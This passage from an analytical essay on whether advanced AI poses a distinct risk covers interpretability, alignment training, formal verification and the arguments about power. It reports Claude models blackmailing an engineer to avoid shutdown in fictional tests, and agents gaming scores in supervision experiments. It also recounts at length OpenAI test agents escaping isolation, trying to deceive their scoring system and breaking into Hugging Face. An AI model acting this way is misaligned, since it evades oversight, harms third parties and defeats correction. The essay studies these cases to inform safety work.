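The changes to the original model supported this account. When the researchers suppressed the Dallas features, the model named other state capitals, and when they suppressed the features for naming a capital, it produced words that were not capitals. They then found the features for California by running the same sentence with Oakland in place of Dallas. When they substituted these for the Texas features as the model processed the original prompt, it answered "Sacramento", although the prompt still mentioned Dallas. A memorised link between Dallas and Austin would not explain that answer. The researchers understood this small piece of the computation well enough to predict the result in a case they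 had not yet tried.

### What the tracing misses

Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They chose their published cases from those successes, and they say even these capture only a small fraction of what the model does. Each diagram covers just one step of the output, usually a word or part of a word, so a 300-word answer would need at least 300 diagrams.

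Copying the attention patterns also leaves unexplained why the model attends to some words and not others. When the researchers studied how the model finds opposites, their diagram could not show one crucial interaction, which seemed to work by changing which words the model attended to.

The method can sometimes reveal the reasons for a particular output better than the model's own explanation. To add 36 and 59, Claude used two routes at once. One produced an estimate of about 92, and the other used the final digits, 6 and 9, to determine that the sum ended in 5. Together they gave 95. When asked how it got the answer, Claude described the school method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens. Lindsey and colleagues think that the model learned to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training data, and learned to do sums by a separate process. Such an explanation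 can be wrong without any intent to deceive.

The feature for adding numbers that end in 6 and 9 was also active in a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where it helped the model predict the year of publication. The journal was founded in 1960, so adding the volume number to 1959 gives the publication year, 1995. Researchers can therefore understand a mechanism on one kind of input without knowing everywhere else the model will use it.

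Tracing has also partly explained why chatbots invent facts. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, features for declining to answer were active by default, and features for familiar names suppressed them. The model did not recognise the name Michael Batkin and said it could not identify his sport. When researchers activated the "known answer" features, it named a sport seemingly at random. But activating the "unknown name" features was not enough to make the model decline a question about Michael Jordan, so the explanation is incomplete.

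### Predicting behaviour in new situations

Most people who use or regulate AI care more about what a model will do than about its internal circuits. Developers can test its behaviour, but not in every situation, so they need to know how far good behaviour in training carries over to situations they haven't tested.

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied a failure of this kind in *Teaching Claude Why*. In fictional tests, Anthropic's Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. At first the company did not know whether its training had accidentally rewarded this behaviour or had failed to discourage it. The researchers now mostly blame a gap in the training. Nearly all the safety training consisted of conversations, whereas in the tests the model acted as an agent with tools. They think that without relevant training, the model treated the test as the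 start of a dramatic story and behaved as AIs often do in science fiction. In one test, it behaved worse when the AI in the story was not named Claude.

The researchers trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples in which an AI resisted a temptation similar to those in three tests. Misbehaviour across the tests fell only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also included the AI's ethical reasons for resisting, the rate fell to about 3%, and with nearly three times as much data it fell to about 1%. But training on these near-copies of the tests did not reduce misbehaviour in separate audits, so a developer who looked only at the test scores would have wrongly thought the problem was almost solved.

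A much less similar set of examples, in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and the AI only gave advice, worked better. Training on 3 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of these examples matched the best test result, which had taken 85 million, and the model also did better in a broader audit. In another experiment, training a model on documents about Anthropic's constitution for Claude and on stories about AIs that behave well reduced its blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

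In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained two models on documents that described different values, then gave both identical alignment training. The models could then adopt different values in new situations, so somebody who inspected only the alignment training could not have predicted the difference.

These experiments give developers useful methods, but no general theory of when a method will work. In Anthropic's *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) says that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The success of the advice examples is consistent with this, because Kutasov and colleagues found them by trying many kinds of data and measuring the results. Some models can also recognise when they are being tested, which makes those measurements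 harder to trust.

### The field at the end of 2026

For years Anthropic's team mainly aimed to understand neural networks completely, by breaking them into parts and describing how the parts interact. Lindsey reports that over the past year the team has shifted substantially towards work that should help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It now investigates why models misbehave and tries to detect misbehavior as it happens. Google DeepMind's team announced a similar shift away from ambitious reverse-engineering a year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

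One reason for the change is that models' written reasoning, which is easier to monitor, may be becoming less useful. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and people or other AI systems can check this text for signs of trouble. But Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning. OpenAI found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra less useful for monitoring than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. If models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, monitors will need to examine the models' internal activity directly.

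Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, is more optimistic about the original aim. He argues that researchers misread the evidence for superposition and that most neurons are understandable as they are. When he and others first studied the image model InceptionV1, they could interpret almost none of the neurons in its last layer. After ordinary improvements to the network's design, with no change in its size or training data, 99–100% became easy to interpret. He says the same approach now works for most neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters.

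testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, an online reply to Goodfire, praises the work but notes that nobody outside the leading companies knows whether it applies to models with secret designs. Even if it does, a label for each neuron is only a start. A person can know every word in a legal contract and still not see what happens when two of its clauses conflict.

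### Is this ignorance unprecedented?

Amodei calls developers' lack of understanding of their AI systems "essentially unprecedented in the history of technology", because programmers write the rules of ordinary software. AI developers, he argues, only set the conditions for growth, as a gardener does with water, sunlight and a trellis, and the internal mechanisms develop by themselves.

Taken literally, the claim is too strong. People have often used drugs and other inventions before they could explain them, and farmers bred better wheat for thousands of years without knowing that genes existed. Amodei's own footnote lists the development of the brain and economies, which are also made by people, as systems that people understand in principle but not in detail.

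People can often manage without knowing how something works if they have long experience of how it behaves. Parents know little about their child's neurons, but they have met many similar children. New wheat varieties differ from old ones in familiar ways, such as yield and hardiness. AI models do a far wider range of things, and developers replace them within months, so people have less time to learn how any one model behaves. This combination of an unknown mechanism, a wide range of behavior and little experience is unusual, and it is a better reason for concern than the unknown mechanism alone.

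Part of the essay is also out of date. In April 2025, Amodei wrote that nobody had seen solid evidence of deception or power-seeking by models in truly real-world situations. By December 2026, Lindsey cited AI systems that had attacked real people's computer systems and tried to cover up unauthorized actions. Amodei hoped that interpretability could reliably detect most problems in models by 2027. He was more confident that it would become a dependable way to diagnose even very advanced AI within five to ten years, but he worried that AI would advance too quickly for that to be soon enough.

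### What theory rules out

Some researchers argue that nobody can ever guarantee that a superintelligent machine is safe, however good interpretability becomes. They rely on Alan Turing's 1936 proof that no program can determine, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop on that input.

If such a checker existed, someone could write a program D that reads the text of any program and uses the checker to predict whether that program stops when given its own text. D then does the opposite of the prediction, running forever if the prediction is "stops" and stopping if it is "runs forever." When D is given its own text, the checker's prediction about D is therefore wrong in both cases, so the checker cannot exist.

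Henry Rice extended this in the 1950s. Rice's theorem covers any property of what a program computes that some programs have and others lack, such as whether the program ever outputs the number 7. For any such property, no procedure can correctly decide whether every given program has it.

In *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (2021), Manuel Alfonseca and colleagues apply the idea to harm. They consider a checker that could tell, for any program and input, whether running the program would harm people. Given a harmless program P, one can build a new program that runs P and then does something harmful if P stops. The new program is harmful exactly when P stops, so the harm checker could also solve Turing's problem, which is impossible. They argue that a superintelligent machine could run any program, so guaranteed containment would need this impossible checker. They add that no general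 procedure can decide whether a machine is superintelligent.

The theorem rules out any single procedure that gives the right answer for every program, but people can still prove that particular programs are safe. For example, a program that prints "hello" and stops will clearly never output 7. A checker can also reject every program that it cannot prove safe. It will reject some harmless programs, but it need never approve a harmful one.

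The theorem also does not distinguish AI from older technology. It applies equally to spreadsheets, games and washing machine software, and engineers have made many of those safe enough.

### Proofs about particular programs

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) shows how much people can establish about particular programs. Working with the company Theorem, the researchers had Claude prove security properties of 123 open-source software libraries. People usually look for crashes in such libraries by fuzzing, which automatically feeds a program huge numbers of unusual inputs. According to the Russian technology site OpenNET (2026), the project converted existing fuzzing tests into exact mathematical statements. Claude then proved that no input of up to 64 megabytes could make the tested programs crash.

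A file of that size has more than 500 million bits, so there are more than 2^500,000,000 possible files. Testing could never cover them all, but a proof can, because it applies to every input at once. The proofs, written for the proof checker Rocq, were about 180 million lines long, and the work uncovered hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed. As with the Riemann hypothesis, nobody has to read all those lines to rely on the result.

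A proof of this kind covers only what somebody has stated exactly. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, stress that a checked proof applies only to its model of the software and its specification, the statement of what the software should do. If the specification for a sorting program requires only that the output be in order, a program that always returns an empty list will pass.

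The hard part of verifying a language model is specifying exactly what it must do. "Never reads outside its own memory" has an exact meaning, but nobody has a definition of "never misleads the user" that is exact and covers every conversation. Engineers can more easily verify the software around the model, such as the program that decides which files an agent may open. People could then run a model they don't understand inside a container they have good reason to trust. The container would not help if the model persuaded someone to let it out, or if people gave it permission to do something harmful.

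### Can a weaker judge supervise a stronger model?

Where proof is impossible, people have to judge a model's work themselves, and that becomes harder as models surpass them. In 2023 researchers at OpenAI proposed a way to study the problem before it becomes acute. A small model plays the human supervisor and labels examples, with some mistakes, and a larger model learns from those labels. The researchers then measure

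share of gap recovered = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

where the ceiling is how well the larger model does when it learns from correct labels. If the teacher scores 60%, the ceiling is 80% and the student scores 70%, the student has recovered half the gap. In the original experiments, a supervisor at the level of GPT-2 could train GPT-4 to perform close to the level of GPT-3.5 on language tasks.

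A student can surpass its teacher because it already knows a lot. If the teacher's mistakes are random, the student may learn the general pattern and ignore them. But if the teacher always prefers the longer answer, the student is likely to learn that pattern too.

The experiment in which Claude agents closed 97% of the gap was a version of this test. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues used a teacher with half a billion parameters and a student with 4 billion. The task was to predict which of two chatbot replies people would prefer. Nine agents worked for five days at a cost of about $18,000. One of their methods gave more weight to the teacher's labels when they agreed with a pattern the agents found inside the student without using any correct answers.

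The results only partly generalized. The best method also worked on mathematics and programming, but another failed on programming. When the researchers applied one of the leading methods to Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production systems, the gain was half a point, too small to distinguish from chance. Wen and colleagues suspect that they had not elicited enough of the model's existing knowledge.

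The agents also sometimes scored well without solving the problem. In mathematics, they found that the most common answer was often right. In programming, they grouped solutions by which AI model had written them and learned which groups contained more correct ones. The researchers could recognize these tricks because they knew the experiment's purpose, and they could measure success because they had the correct answers. People who supervise a system on a question nobody can answer have no correct answers to check its work against.

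A newer experiment by some of the same researchers avoids that difficulty. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) asked AI agents to reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour that existing tests can score, including deception and flattery. The agents' best methods beat those of 28 experienced human researchers, who had up to eight hours each. The agents' methods also worked on a test the agents had not used and on models up to 4.7 times as large. Chen, Wen and Kirchner chose these failures partly because they could check fixes with a test instead of relying on fallible human judgement. They warn that an automated researcher's errors could go undetected on tasks that are hard to supervise. The experiment is good evidence that AI can help to fix known faults, but much weaker evidence that people can supervise AI on work they cannot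 judge.

### Can AI explain AI?

A model with a billion features is too large for people to study one feature at a time, so AI will have to do much of the explaining, and it has begun to. Anthropic has trained Claude to translate its own internal states into ordinary language, and has found an internal "workspace" that holds thoughts that don't appear in the model's output. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved tool for reading out the concepts a model uses between the question and the answer.

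Such explanations can be plausible and wrong, as Claude's account of its arithmetic was. Researchers have no equivalent of Lean's kernel to check them, so they have to test the predictions that follow from each explanation. If an AI system labels a feature as representing Texas, a second system can use that label to predict which new passages will activate the feature. Researchers can also change the feature and see what happens, as they did with Dallas and Austin.

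An explanation of a model can predict its behavior well on ordinary inputs and still miss a rare danger. If a model lies once in 10,000 conversations, the explanation "this model is honest" will be right in the other 9,999, but users most need to know that it sometimes lies. Researchers therefore have to look for unusual cases in which a false explanation would fail.

The explainer also needs to be somewhat independent of the model. If both came from the same training, they may share blind spots, and a model that had learned to conceal something might produce explanations that conceal it too. Several explainers would help only as far as their errors differ.

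The most direct way to test whether an explainer deserves trust is to hide a flaw in a model and see whether the explainer finds it. Anthropic has tried this with human investigators. One team gave a model a flaw, such as a tendency to exploit loopholes in its tasks, and several other teams tried to find it. Amodei reports that several of them succeeded, some with the help of interpretability tools. AI explainers could take the same test thousands of times, which would give them a measurable record, though it would be most informative about the kinds of flaw people had thought to plant.

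## Would greater intelligence give AI power over people?

An AI system that nobody fully understands threatens human control only if it can act against people's wishes and keep doing so. The third step of the argument for a distinct risk is that very capable systems could do this, because intelligence brings power.

### Russell's gorillas

Stuart Russell, co-author of the most widely used AI textbook, illustrates the worry with gorillas in his 2019 book *Human Compatible*. Gorillas are far stronger than people, but their survival depends on what people do with forests. Humans gained this power through intelligence, and hardly any of them wish gorillas harm. Russell asks whether people could keep control of their future in a world with machines much more intelligent than they are.

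The comparison with gorillas does show that a species can lose control of its future to a more intelligent one that is merely indifferent to it. But people design AI, choose what it learns, test it for dangerous behaviour and supply its energy, and gorillas did none of this for early humans. Humans also needed more than individual intelligence to gain power over gorillas. A lone person without tools would lose a fight with a gorilla, and large populations needed many thousands of years to develop rifles and chainsaws.

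Designing a system gives people an advantage only if they can also predict and correct what it does. AI developers can do this to some extent, but not reliably. People are therefore better placed than gorillas were, though we cannot tell from the comparison by how much.

### MIRI's four claims

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation that wants a worldwide halt to the development of superintelligence, makes a more detailed case. MIRI's *The Problem*, which appeared in 2025, uses the word for AI that substantially surpasses humans at everything, including science and war. At a minimum, MIRI pictures a small nation of brilliant scientists who think 10,000 times as fast as ordinary people, so it has much more in mind than a machine that beats one person. The argument makes four claims:

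1. AI progress will not stop at the human level.
2. A superintelligent system will pursue goals persistently.
3. Its goals will be the wrong ones.
4. A superintelligent system with the wrong goals will wipe out humanity.

The claim about progress has the best evidence. Within a year, AI went from never beating the weakest professional Go players to never losing to the strongest. Transistors can switch at least ten million times faster than neurons can fire. The mathematical results of 2026 are further evidence. But all these successes come from tasks with a clear score, so expecting similar progress in every human ability is an extrapolation.

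The claim about goals rests mostly on reasoning about what long tasks require. MIRI uses "goal" to mean that a system keeps working towards an outcome when something gets in the way, as the chess program Stockfish does when an opponent blocks its plan. This does not assume that AI has desires or feelings. Nobody can finish a year-long engineering project without this persistence, and companies want AI that can finish such projects.

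Persistence could then make a system resist correction. Suppose an agent completes its task 90% of the time if left alone, but there is a 20% chance that its operator switches it off first. Its chance of success is then 0.8 × 0.9 = 72%. Disabling the switch would raise that to 90%, so an agent that valued only success would disable it. Money, computing power and access would also help with almost any task. But if training also made the agent count disabling the switch as a loss equal to the value of a completed task, its expected score for doing so would be 0.9 − 1 = −0.1, compared with 0.72 for leaving the switch alone, so it would leave it alone. The argument is sound for a system that pursues one result regardless of anything else. Whether developers will build such a system depends on what training leads it to value.

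MIRI expects training to give AI the wrong goals, mainly because of an analogy with evolution. Natural selection favoured people who left more descendants, but it gave them a taste for sugar and fat rather than a wish to have as many descendants as possible. That taste was a good guide to nutrition until people invented junk food. The analogy is imperfect because developers inspect their results and plan corrections, which evolution never did. More direct evidence is that Claude models sometimes blackmailed a fictional engineer, which Anthropic had not intended. Further training greatly reduced that behaviour, so the evidence gives stronger support to MIRI's claim that training can produce the wrong goals than to its claim that it almost certainly will.

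MIRI replies that success with today's models is little comfort, because a system with no real chance to seize power may behave well for that reason alone, and the first real test would come when failure was fatal. This objection is weaker if a long period separates today's models from systems that could seize power. One commenter on *The problem*, the version of the essay on the forum LessWrong, estimated that three years of work on systems near human level would make a takeover about a third as likely.

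The claim about extinction depends most heavily on analogy. MIRI compares humanity to crabgrass on a building site, which the builders destroy without hating it. Some economists would object that even a much more productive party gains from trade with a weaker one. MIRI answers that people stopped keeping horses for transport once they had cars. Suppose a person's work is worth $10 a day to an AI system, but the land and energy the person uses would be worth $15. The system gains more by taking the land and energy than by trading. If police, courts and armies make taking them cost $8 a day, the system gains only $7 and does better to trade. The outcome therefore depends on how much power the system has, which is the point in dispute.

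MIRI's research leadership puts the chance of extinction at more than 90% unless governments act aggressively. That is a very confident estimate to base on an argument whose last two claims rely so heavily on comparisons with evolution, weeds and horses.

### The limits outside the machine

Russell has also compared the world to a larger chessboard on which machines will one day make better moves than people. In chess, though, both sides start with the same pieces, and a program with only its king left cannot win, however well it plays.

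This distinction is central to Narayanan and Kapoor's case. They define power as the ability to modify one's environment, and they think the debate should be about power rather than intelligence. In their account, greater AI capability leads to loss of control in two stages. The capability must first give a system power, and people must then lose control of that system. Researchers who fear superintelligence tend to think the first stage can't be stopped, so they try to align powerful systems with human interests. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather stop capable systems from becoming powerful.

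*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* argues that many of the limits on an AI system's power lie outside it, so it cannot remove them by improving its own design. An agent may know how to move money between two accounts, but the bank still has to accept its credentials. A perfect blueprint for a chip factory does not supply the machines or the electricity. A regulator can refuse to license a drug no matter how intelligent its inventor is.

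Physical processes also take time, so even a system that thinks 10,000 times as fast as people has to wait for its experiments to finish. MIRI accepts this, but expects a superintelligent system to reduce the delays by planning each test as carefully as engineers plan a space probe, and by running faster experiments with tiny machines or microorganisms. These methods could shorten the wait, but nobody knows by how much.

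People remove many of the limits on AI's power themselves. An agent that can read email, spend money and change software is more useful than one that has to ask, so its owner has a reason to grant it access. *AI is Not Normal Technology* notes that the US armed forces already use AI widely and that the Pentagon asked for unrestricted use of Anthropic's leading model for "all lawful purposes". It also responds to the common objection that the most powerful people are rarely the cleverest, arguing that powerful people hire clever ones and that an AI system could hire people too.

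Narayanan and Kapoor expect markets to discourage reckless access, because poorly controlled AI makes too many errors to be good business. They cite self-driving cars. Waymo, which reportedly has a strong safety culture, leads the industry, while Cruise fell behind after losing its licence, and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. The example is encouraging for public failures such as crashes, whose victims can sue, but a system that works well for years before it fails badly would earn its owner money and trust in the meantime. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that companies neglect safety when the harm falls on other people, and want regulation to fill that gap.

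Intelligence can also help a system gain access that nobody meant to give it. The system could persuade people, which AI already does better than experts in experiments, break into computers, or make discoveries and sell them. A more capable system can therefore overcome some limits that lie outside it. For example, it could hack a bank's password check, although hacking would not shorten the time a crop needs to grow.

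### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, AI agents from OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had been using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could hack. Each agent had to exploit a particular software flaw to retrieve hidden data. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and intended each to work alone, without internet access.

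Many of them escaped these restrictions. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board within about five days. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. About 95% of those involved were copies of an unreleased research model, and nearly all the rest were of GPT-5.6 Sol.

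The trouble began with tasks the agents could not solve. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the test's 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the board were among those 198. Agents soon worked out how to produce the hidden data without using the intended flaw. But they wrongly assumed that OpenAI would also check how they had obtained it, so they began looking for ways to deceive the scoring system.

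METR concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the scoring worked. Early reports, including one in Fortune (2026), had said they were looking for answers to the test. In a sample of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, 97 showed interest in the scoring system and 89 in solutions or records of earlier attempts. Sixty-six wanted shared infrastructure or login details more generally, and 21 wanted to help the other agents. The agents could have earned full marks without the attack by submitting the data they already had.

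These figures for motives are less certain than the number of agents. The three investigators had six days at OpenAI and more than a thousand very long transcripts, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol for much of the reading. Copies of that model had taken part in the attack. METR found no sign that the model lied in its analysis but could not rule this out.

The incident supports part of MIRI's argument. Nobody told the agents to acquire power, and their goal was only to pass a test, but they gathered access and login details because these might be useful. The agents often acknowledged in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task. One agent's reason for continuing was "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue".

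Self-preservation mattered less than a simple reading of MIRI's argument would suggest. Some agents volunteered for experiments that were likely to end their runs, because the results would help the rest. This is consistent with MIRI's argument, which is that a system will protect its goal, with survival only as a means to it. But these agents had adopted a goal from one another that nobody had set for them, which makes their behaviour harder to predict than Stockfish's.

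Moral objections had some effect. A few agents refused to take part, and one vetoed a plan to email a stranger from a hacked account. But of 533 agents active on the board around the time of the attack, more than 90% joined in. METR's search found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that tried.

The agents gained control of dozens of Hugging Face's servers and copied a limited amount of private data. Early on 12 July a large share of them stopped running at the same moment, including all eleven that METR identified as the main coordinators. METR does not know why, but suspects that some outside process ended their runs. By then the attack had yielded nothing useful about the scoring. Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents on 13 July. Agents then gained full control of a research cluster inside OpenAI, and the company did not detect them until 19 July.

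Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly describe much of this as a failure to take ordinary precautions. OpenAI had software that monitors its models' written reasoning but had not used it in these tests. The company says the current version of that software would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face. It also found that the safeguards in its public products can make such behaviour over 100 times rarer. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company failed to act on several earlier signs that its models were breaking out of test environments.

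However, the agents' isolation was itself a limit outside the machine, and OpenAI had tested it. The agents got past it by finding unknown flaws, which less capable agents could not have done. But they still ran on computers that OpenAI could switch off, and Hugging Face shut out those that remained. Such limits can hold against a capable system, but people have to keep checking which ones it can get past.

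None of the agents was superintelligent, even compared with one person. METR thinks that together they achieved things a single agent of similar ability probably could not have, even with much more time. They evaded one company's oversight for days with far less ability than humanity has collectively.

### Superiority without catastrophe

Surpassing humanity's collective intelligence would not be enough to cause a catastrophe. Stockfish plays chess better than everyone on Earth, but it can only choose moves. MIRI accepts that a superintelligent system buried deep underground without a network connection would be harmless, though useless. It also accepts that persistence is good in a system with good goals. Its argument for disaster therefore depends on the system having both the wrong goals and enough access to act on them.

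An obedient system could still be dangerous if its users had bad goals. Nielsen (2025), in a talk on why experts disagree about superintelligence, argues that the fundamental danger is the power it would confer, including easier ways to make dangerous technologies. He thinks many people find a rogue machine implausible and wrongly conclude that there is no existential risk. His argument is a better reason to think the danger is serious than to think it is new, because people have always used powerful tools to harm one another.

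### Catastrophe by accumulation

AI might also cause a catastrophe even if no system surpasses humanity. The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh contrasts a decisive AI catastrophe, in which one event destroys or disempowers humanity, with an accumulative one. In the accumulative case, AI causes many smaller harms that weaken economic and political systems until they can no longer withstand a shock.

Harms that look tolerable one at a time can be disastrous together. Suppose a society can absorb a shock of up to 100 units, on an invented scale, before essential services collapse. AI-assisted fraud, sudden job losses and a flood of false news each reduce that capacity by 15 units, leaving 55. A cyberattack of 60 units, which the society would once have survived, now makes those services collapse.

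*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes such gradual scenarios for assuming uninterrupted progress in AI. This is a problem for the accumulative account, because crises that damage economies would probably also reduce investment in AI and interrupt the supply of chips. But AI systems already in use could keep causing harm even if progress stopped.

If Kasirzadeh is right, AI could be an existential risk without being a very distinctive one. Fraud, unemployment and propaganda are old problems, and wars and pandemics also leave societies less able to cope with the next shock. The account exposes a weakness in methods that assess hazards one by one, but regulators can partly correct it by studying how hazards combine, as they do when they test whether banks could survive several kinds of loss at once.

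### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, argues that people could slowly lose their influence over the systems that run society, without any sudden leap in AI or any hostile machine. Economies and governments serve people partly because they depend on people. Companies need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. If AI did this work more cheaply, companies and states would have less reason to consider what people want.

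Suppose a government raises 80% of its revenue from taxes on wages. A general strike would quickly cost it most of its income, so it has to listen to the strikers. If wages later supply only 10% and taxes on automated companies supply the rest, the government can ignore them. The companies can also use their wealth to lobby for laws that favour more automation, which further reduces the share of revenue from wages. Each decision may be profitable or popular at the time, even if hardly anyone would have chosen the final result.

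Oil-rich states are a partial precedent. Rulers who live off oil have less need to bargain with taxpayers, and many of these states are autocracies. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, so citizens do not inevitably lose their influence. But even an autocracy needs people to serve in its army and staff its ministries, and sufficiently capable AI could replace them too.

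This account gives a better reason than Kasirzadeh's to think the risk is different in kind. Earlier machines took over particular jobs, but people remained necessary to almost every institution. AI that could replace people nearly everywhere would remove this source of human influence. It could do so without surpassing humanity, by doing most work adequately at a lower price. Aligning each system with its owner would not solve the problem, because people could still lose influence even if every system did exactly what its owner asked.

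Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to be adopted slowly, which would give people time to respond, but people would have to act while institutions still depended on them. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect a growing share of human work to consist of controlling AI and specifying what it should do. If that work requires judgement, people will keep some bargaining power because institutions will still need them. But employers could eventually do without the work if it consists of approving decisions that nobody has examined.

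## How does advanced AI differ from earlier dangerous technologies?

Nuclear weapons, engineered pathogens, aircraft and automated trading can all cause disasters, and governments have managed them with mixed success. The table compares AI with these four technologies on five properties that could set it apart.

| Property | Advanced AI | Nuclear weapons | Engineered pathogens | Aviation | Automated finance |
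|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forms its own plans | Yes, when people run it as an agent | No | No | Partly: an autopilot follows a route that people chose | Partly: programs choose trades in pursuit of a fixed aim |
| Helps to build its successor | Yes, it writes code and runs experiments | No | Partly: it copies itself with random changes | No | Partly: programs help to tune new programs |
| Works across fields | Yes | No | No | No | No |
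| Can respond to safeguards | Yes, by planning around them | No, though the states that own them can | Yes, through natural selection | No | Partly: programs adjust to rivals and trading rules |
| Its makers lack a theory of its behaviour | Yes, for the most part | No | Partly: genes are a poor guide to how a new virus will spread | No | Partly: people understand each program, but not how thousands will interact |

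At least one of the other four technologies in the table shares each of AI's five properties except breadth, but none has all five. Electricity and computers share AI's breadth. Sienicki and Sienicki say it is hard to defend the claim that AI is fundamentally unlike everything before it, because automated planning, learning from feedback and copying software all have long histories. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor say they mean that people should treat AI like other powerful general-purpose technologies, not that technologies can be sorted into normal and abnormal ones. Unusual properties therefore count against their view only if those properties would make that treatment fail.

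### The nearest precedents

Software that makes plans is decades old. In 1999 a NASA program called Remote Agent briefly ran the spacecraft Deep Space 1, choosing and ordering its activities. Engineers had specified the kinds of action it could combine. Today's agents can write a new program during a task, so nobody can list their possible actions beforehand. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that an agent can keep acting while its errors accumulate. The Hugging Face break-in showed that this kind of planning doesn't require superhuman ability.

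Machines have also long helped to build better machines. Lathes cut the parts for more precise lathes, and engineers have used computers to design chips for decades. People decided what to improve, whereas AI now makes some of those decisions. For example, Sienicki and Sienicki describe AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model proposes algorithms and a program scores them. It improved parts of the infrastructure used to train AI, though they distinguish this from open-ended self-improvement.

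Somebody also has to check the improvements. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) identifies no research on how people could oversee the huge volume of code and experiments that automated AI research produces. It also finds no documented case of a leading AI company's products using "scalable oversight", meaning methods for supervising systems that may outperform their supervisors. AI can help build its successor long before it exceeds human ability. To take over the whole process, it would have to match the organisations that build AI, which would require much less ability than surpassing civilisation.

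The computer is the nearest precedent for AI's range of uses, since it can run a payroll or guide a missile. But a computer needs a separate program for each job, while one trained model can do many jobs, which makes its hazards harder to list. An inspector can work out most of the ways a boiler might fail because a boiler does only one thing. A fault in a widely used model could also affect many users at once, as already happens with ordinary software. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, grounding flights and disrupting hospitals. A model with mediocre abilities could cause a similar failure, so the danger from breadth does not depend on AI surpassing human abilities.

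Engineers can protect people from dam accidents by estimating how often parts fail, because a dam does not respond to a stronger spillway. Burglars do respond to better locks, so engineers who protect people from them have to imagine what a clever opponent would try. AI may require this second kind of engineering, even though people build it themselves. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) note in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that leading AI systems can frequently tell when people are testing them and sometimes adapt their behaviour. The closest precedent is Volkswagen's diesel cars, whose software recognised emissions tests and reduced pollution only while the tests were running. Volkswagen's engineers wrote that software on purpose, whereas AI developers may get similar behaviour without intending it. A system can evade one company's tests without being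 more capable than humanity, but it would probably have to be more capable than humanity to evade everyone's safeguards indefinitely.

Of the ways AI differs from earlier dangerous technologies, the lack of a theory of how it works is the least related to its ability. Interpretability researchers can explain only parts of today's models, but small, weak neural networks were hard to explain too. Greater ability makes the lack of a theory more dangerous but doesn't cause it.

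### Could a nuclear explosion ignite the atmosphere?

The basic theory of nuclear fission gave physicists more than six years before the first nuclear test to work out what a bomb might do. Otto Hahn discovered in December 1938 that a uranium nucleus can split. Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch finished the basic theory within weeks, as Ord (2022) recounts in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*.

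In 1942 Edward Teller asked a small group of physicists at Berkeley whether the heat of an atomic bomb could make nitrogen nuclei in the air react with one another. Those reactions would release more heat, which might ignite the surrounding air and eventually the whole atmosphere. Robert Oppenheimer was alarmed enough to consult his superior, Arthur Compton.

Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller set out the answer in report LA-602 of the Los Alamos laboratory, dated August 1946. They wrote it a year after the first test, so the wartime argument may have differed in detail. The report compares the rate at which hot air would gain energy from nuclear reactions with the rate at which it would lose energy. The gain is proportional to

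N · σ · v · Q

where N is the number of nitrogen nuclei in each cubic centimetre, σ is the size of the target that one nucleus presents to another, v is their relative speed and Q is the energy that each reaction releases. The main loss comes from electrons, which give off radiation as they fly past nuclei. Air is transparent to this radiation, so the energy escapes. If the loss is greater than the gain at every temperature, heated air cools down and the fire goes out.

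Nobody had measured σ for two nitrogen nuclei, so the three physicists chose a value that exaggerated the danger. They assumed that any two nuclei that touched would react, which gave a σ of 2 barns (a barn is 10⁻²⁴ square centimetres). Measured values for reactions between nitrogen and neutrons reached only about an eighth of a barn. They also assumed that each reaction released 17.7 million electronvolts and that all this energy stayed where it would do most to sustain the reaction.

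Even so, the loss exceeded the gain at every temperature. The margin shrank as the air got hotter, and just above 10 million electronvolts, or more than 100 billion degrees, the loss was only about 1.6 times the gain. Since the gain is proportional to σ, nitrogen would have had to be 60% more reactive than the exaggerated figure for the fire to spread.

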